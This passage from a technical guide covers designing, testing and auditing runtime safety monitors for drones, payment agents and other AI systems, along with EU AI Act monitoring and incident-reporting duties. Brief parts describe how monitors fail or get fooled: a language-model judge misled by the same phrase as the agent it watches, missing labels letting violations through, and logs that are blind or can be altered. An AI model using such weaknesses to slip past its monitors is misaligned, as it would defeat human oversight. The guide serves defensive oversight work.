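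| Worst-case delay | Longest time from the start of the danger to the safe state | Measuring on a computer that has nothing else to do |

The time budget has to cover the slowest reaction rather than the average one, and the slowest reaction may take longer than any delay seen in testing. For a small program on its own processor, engineers can calculate an upper limit by finding the slowest path through the code. They cannot do this for a language model reached over a network, so they need a timer that starts the fallback if no answer arrives in time. They should also measure delays under heavy load. Knight Capital's main risk monitor fell behind during heavy trading, when a runaway program does the most damage.

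### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is a violation. The monitor catches 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions:

- 100 are violations, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

```
share of alarms that are right = 99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%
```

Only about one alarm in a hundred flags a real violation. A person who spends two minutes on each alarm would need 337 hours to find the 99 violations, and would probably have alarm fatigue by then.

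Catching every violation would barely change this figure. Reducing the false alarms changes it a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

A second check can have a similar effect. If it examines only the flagged actions, has the same error rates and makes errors independently of the first, it will confirm 98 of the 99 violations and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About half of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the second check misses one more violation and adds some delay.

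### How many tests are enough

Engineers call each occasion on which a monitor has to act a "demand". Suppose a company wants to show that its monitor fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n demands in a row without a failure would be 0.999^n. The company needs enough demands to bring that chance down to 5%:

```
0.999^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
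```

At 95% confidence, about 3,000 demands without a failure support the claim that a monitor fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A monitor with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. For other targets, dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives the approximate number of failure-free demands needed for the same confidence.

| Target failure rate | Demands without a failure | Time needed at one demand a day |
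|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

If the monitor fails on one demand, the company needs about 4,740 demands in total to support the same 1-in-1,000 claim. It cannot discard the failed run and start again with the same monitor, because even a poor monitor would eventually pass.

Most of these demands have to be simulated. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 simulated approaches to a fence take 25 hours. The statistical calculation assumes that the demands are independent and resemble those in real use, so the wind has to vary between simulations. The count also applies to only one version of the monitor. If a supplier updates the language model that labels the facts, the earlier tests are much weaker evidence about the new version.

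Many published results rest on far fewer cases. The Soteria monitor let no violations through in 207 tasks, which on its own supports a violation rate below about 1 in 70 for tasks of that kind. If a monitor is small, a mathematical proof can cover every input to the program, so testing can focus on what the proof leaves out, such as the sensors, the wiring and the fallback.

### Injecting faults

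Ordinary tests mostly show how a monitor behaves when its own parts work. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and watch what happens.

| Injected fault | Suitable reaction |
|---|---|
| The position reading freezes at its last value | Treat the position as unknown once the reading is too old |
| Two position sources disagree | Run a self-test, then use a fallback that needs neither source |
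| The labelling model returns an error | Hold any action that nobody can undo |
| Messages arrive late or in the wrong order | Sort them by timestamp and allow for their age |
| The log storage is full | Keep enforcing the rules and alert the operator |
| The order to stop has no effect | Move to the next fallback |

A frozen reading is especially dangerous because it can satisfy a rule indefinitely. If the altimeter sticks at 80 metres, the rule *always (altitude ≤ 120 m)* appears satisfied however high the drone climbs. Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor check that its inputs are valid before using them. They also say that a real violation should trigger the fallback, while an abnormal result that may come from a faulty reading should trigger a self-test. The time budget must also cover the self-test.

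In a text monitor, wrong labels are equivalent to a broken sensor. The C-Trace study tested this by randomly deleting labels, and violations got through even when only a tenth of the labels were missing. A company can run the same test on its own agent before release, and can add the errors its labelling model actually makes, which are rarely random.

Engineers should also test monitor faults and violations together. A broken monitor does no harm until the main system misbehaves, so testing either one alone misses the dangerous case.

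### Testing the fallback where it has to work

A fallback has to be safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, but engineers often test it from an easy starting point, such as a slow hover in the middle of the field.

Testing the drone only at its planned speed of 15 metres per second would miss a failure that a tailwind could cause. The alarm line is 31 metres inside the fence, and at the planned speed the drone needs 30.75 metres to react and stop. If a tailwind pushes it to 16 metres per second, it needs 34.4 metres and ends up more than 3 metres outside the fence.

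The number of starting states grows quickly. Five speeds, four wind conditions, three battery levels, two loads and nine motor conditions (all eight working, or any one failed) make 1,080 combinations. Engineers can simulate all of them and then test the few with the smallest margins in real flights, because the simulator may be wrong about these extreme cases.

The test should run from the first dangerous reading to the safe state, with the real monitor triggering the response. Separate tests of the monitor and the parachute can both succeed even if the cable between them is loose. The conditions that designers assumed must also match actual use, and Brat and Pai list this check separately for the monitor and the fallback. For example, passing tests at 100 metres does not show that a parachute will work for an operator who flies at 20 metres.

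### Shared causes of failure

A monitor adds little protection if it fails together with the system it watches. Suppose the main controller fails on 1 flight in 100 and the monitor fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 flight in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a loss of power:

```
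0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1 flight in 900
```

The combined failure rate is now eleven times higher. A better monitor would hardly help, because even a perfect one that shared the power supply would only reduce the rate to 1 flight in 1,000.

Testing should check whether the monitor shares sensors, power supplies, processors or networks with the system it watches. Less obviously, the two may share a clock, a map or, if one team wrote both programs, a misunderstanding of the rule. If a language model judges an agent built on the same model, a phrase that misleads one will probably mislead the other. A judge from a different developer is better but may have learned from much the same text. For a limit on payments, a conventional program that reads the amount directly from the bank's software shares much less with the agent.

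A monitor can rarely be completely separate from the system it checks. A drone has one airframe, and its monitor usually has to rely on some of the same satellites as its autopilot. Brat and Pai therefore ask engineers to make the monitor independent "to the extent possible" and to identify and manage the dependencies that remain. A practical test is to disconnect each shared part in turn and see whether the system still reaches a safe state.

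### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, just like one watching a system that obeys its rules. The usual protection is a watchdog, a simple timer that starts the fallback unless the monitor keeps resetting it. The monitor should reset the timer only after it has processed a new reading. Otherwise, a monitor that is still running but no longer receives data will keep resetting the timer, and the fallback will not start.

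The right next step depends on the setting. A drone can land, and a payment system can hold its payments. An insulin pump that has lost its forecast should probably return to the patient's usual background rate and sound an alert, because stopping the insulin would be dangerous.

Some failures, such as a jammed parachute, stay hidden because the broken part only has to work in an emergency. If such a part fails on average once in 1,000 days and the operator tests it every 100 days, a failure goes unnoticed for 50 days on average. The part is therefore out of action about 5% of the time. Daily testing reduces this to 0.05%. Operators can't fire a parachute every day, so they often test what they can, such as the electrical circuit, and replace the rest on a schedule.

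### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties related to monitoring apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Others are built into products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

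The table follows the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

| Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Testing | Test before release against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance |
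| Logging | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life, and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and interrupt the system |
| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup or fail-safe plans |
| Post-market monitoring | Collect and review experience from use, and correct problems |
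| Serious incidents | Report them, investigate them and take corrective action |

None of these duties explicitly requires an automatic runtime monitor, although one can help with most of them. The Act's "post-market monitoring" is different: a provider reviews experience from many customers over months to decide whether the product needs changing. A runtime monitor supplies some of the data for that review. Providers must first remove risks through design where technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, so they cannot use a monitor as a substitute for a feasible design fix.

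While an AI system is in use, its deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that normal use of the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

A monitor may also come under the Act, because the amended definition of a "safety component" covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A neural network that watches for failures in a medical device could therefore count as a high-risk system, while a short program that compares a reading with a fixed limit probably would not count as AI. This gives companies a legal as well as a technical reason to keep monitors simple.

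Other laws cover many of the machines discussed so far. Cars and aircraft have their own safety rules, and the EU intends to add similar requirements to those rules. The amendment moved machinery into the same group.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The law firm Cooley lists the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

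Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new units of an unchanged product. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Whether companies must already report serious incidents is less clear. The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the reporting duty is in a different chapter. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company whose system has seriously hurt someone should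 take legal advice before relying on that reading.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the kinds of serious harm listed in the table. The deadlines come from the European Commission's official online version of *Article 73* of the Act.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of laws that protect individuals | 2 days |
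| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete. For medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties.

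The reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company with a poor monitor could meet the 15-day deadline and still report a year after the harm. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), would show this delay because it has separate entries for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the date the company learned it had to report the incident.

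The provider must investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. After an accident, the provider should save a copy of the monitor, its rules and its logs before its engineers correct the faulty rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of the reports, and a pattern is hard to find if each provider has overwritten its evidence.

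### Who sets the reaction time

The Act sets reporting deadlines in days but gives no comparable figures for the reaction that prevents the harm. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and that the system halt in a safe state, but it does not specify how quickly. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the provider must work out a suitable time and justify it. The UN driving rules take a similar approach, while the EU's trading rules set a five-second limit for an alert.

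If the required reaction time is left open, a provider may install a stop button without calculating whether anyone could press it in time. If nobody could, the provider also needs an automatic response. An assessor can raise this because the provider must choose its test metrics in advance. The provider should be able to produce the time budget it wrote down before the tests and the slowest reaction it then measured.

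ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. This includes whether people can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes between the system and a person, the cost of that transfer, and how to test all of this. Its treatment of the transfer is useful because an operator taking control needs to understand what the system was doing and what it has left unfinished, as well as being able to stop it. The specification is a general framework, so each provider still has to work out the reaction time in seconds.

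The European standards for the AI Act are unfinished. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and logging (prEN 18229-1) as still open for public comment. The quality management standard was furthest along, with approval by member states and publication expected that summer. The Commission must also harmonise each standard before companies can use it to show that they meet the legal requirements. A provider designing a monitor now should record more than the drafts require, because it cannot recreate readings it never stored.

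### Keeping the evidence

Six kinds of record allow an assessor who arrives months later to reconstruct what the monitor received, which rule it applied and what happened next.

| Record | What to keep | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule versions | Formula, thresholds, owner, approval, and when each version took effect | Whether the monitor applied the approved limit |
| Traces | Raw readings or text, as well as the labels | Whether the labels were right |
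| Verdicts | Each verdict and the steps that led to it | Whether a second run gives the same result |
| Interventions | The blocked or replaced action, the response and the state reached | Whether the response prevented the harm |
| Delays | Times of the first dangerous reading, alarm, decision, start of the response and safe state | Which part of the reaction used up the time budget |
| Overrides | Who overrode the monitor, why, and what followed | Whether the rule is wrong or staff ignore it |

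The times recorded in the rule versions can determine whether an action counts as a violation. Suppose an agent sends €11,500 without approval at 11:58, and at noon the company raises the approval limit from €10,000 to €12,000. An auditor who has only the current rule will find no violation.

An auditor who has the raw trace can run the monitor again. If the new verdicts differ from the stored ones, either the trace is incomplete or something in the monitor has changed. A language model may also label the same text differently on a second run, so the company should store the original labels too.

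Brat and Pai also recommend recording data that could reveal a problem before an incident. If a drone's smallest distance from its fence shrinks from 12 metres to 5 over several months, it has broken no rule, but something is getting worse. They ask for two-way links between requirements and code, so that an assessor can find the code for each rule and the reason for each piece of code.

Six months may be too short for some of these records. Bias in a recruitment system, for example, may become visible only after a year of decisions. Technical documentation must remain available for ten years under the Act, and a company could also keep its records of interventions and overrides for longer than the minimum. Full traces are harder to keep because they often contain personal data, which the company may have to delete. The agent should not be able to change its logs.

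### Why a clean log may mean a blind monitor

Several faults can produce a log without violations even when the system has broken its rules. The sensor may be frozen, the events may never reach the monitor, or someone may have switched the rule off. The rule's condition may also never be met. For example, *Always (large_transfer implies approved)* is true of every trace in which the labelling function fails to recognise any large transfers. An assessor should therefore check how often each rule's condition was met. If a company made 40,000 transfers and the log contains no large ones, the assessor should check the labels first.

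A monitor that raises no alarms may be faulty. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless actions. If it is working and its errors are independent, the chance of no alarms is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An operator who knows the normal number of alarms can set a lower limit on that number as well as an upper one.

A company can test its monitor directly by planting harmless violations in live operation. For example, it could have a test account request an unapproved transfer to another account the company owns. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted violations, it probably catches around 90% of similar real ones. This estimate is a poor guide to kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, so people other than the monitor's builders should design some of the planted violations.

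Reviewing a random sample of actions that raised no alarm is also useful, but only for finding common violations. If 300 such actions contain no violations, the true rate among them is probably below 1%. If violations occur once in 10,000 actions, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 on average to find one.

### Does monitoring invite superficial compliance?

Critics of compulsory audits object that companies will produce the required paperwork without becoming safer. According to research cited by Alamdari and colleagues, AI audits are inconsistent, auditors often have limited access to models and data, and the people harmed are rarely involved. The same research concludes that without clear standards and enforcement, even compulsory audits may produce only superficial compliance. Monitors could make this worse, since a company can write a rule it never breaks and then present many "no violation"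 verdicts. The AI Act leaves room for this by letting providers choose many of their own thresholds.

Like the researchers they draw on, Alamdari and colleagues favour explicit criteria that an outsider can verify, instead of asking whether a system is "safe" or "fair". A formal rule meets this requirement better than most policies do. An assessor can read it, run it on a stored trace and find a case it fails to cover, which isn't possible with a promise to use AI responsibly.

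The reply works only if the assessor can question the rule as well as the verdicts. An exact rule is still superficial if it covers the wrong thing, and specification errors are common even when everyone means well. The assessor therefore needs access to raw traces, permission to plant violations, and contact with people the system affects, who may know of harms that no rule mentions. If a company refuses all three, its monitor's verdicts deserve little weight.

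These questions bring out most of the weaknesses described above:

1. Which harm does each rule prevent, and who approved its current wording and thresholds?
2. What is the time budget, and how long did the slowest measured reaction take?
3. How many violations did the monitor miss or catch too late, out of how many, and who chose the test cases?
4. How many alarms does it raise in a normal week, and what share of them are right?
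5. Which sensors, models, power supplies, networks and data does it share with the system it watches?
6. From which starting states did engineers test the fallback, and which states did they leave out?
7. When did the monitor last catch a planted violation in live operation?
8. How often do staff override it, and what happened afterwards?
9. Can an outsider rerun a stored trace and get the same verdicts?
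10. What has changed since the last full test, including any updates by suppliers?
11. Which harms can the monitor not observe, and what protects people from those?
12. What happens if the monitor stops working now?

The best way to answer the last question is with a demonstration in which the assessor switches off the monitor under safe conditions and times what happens next.
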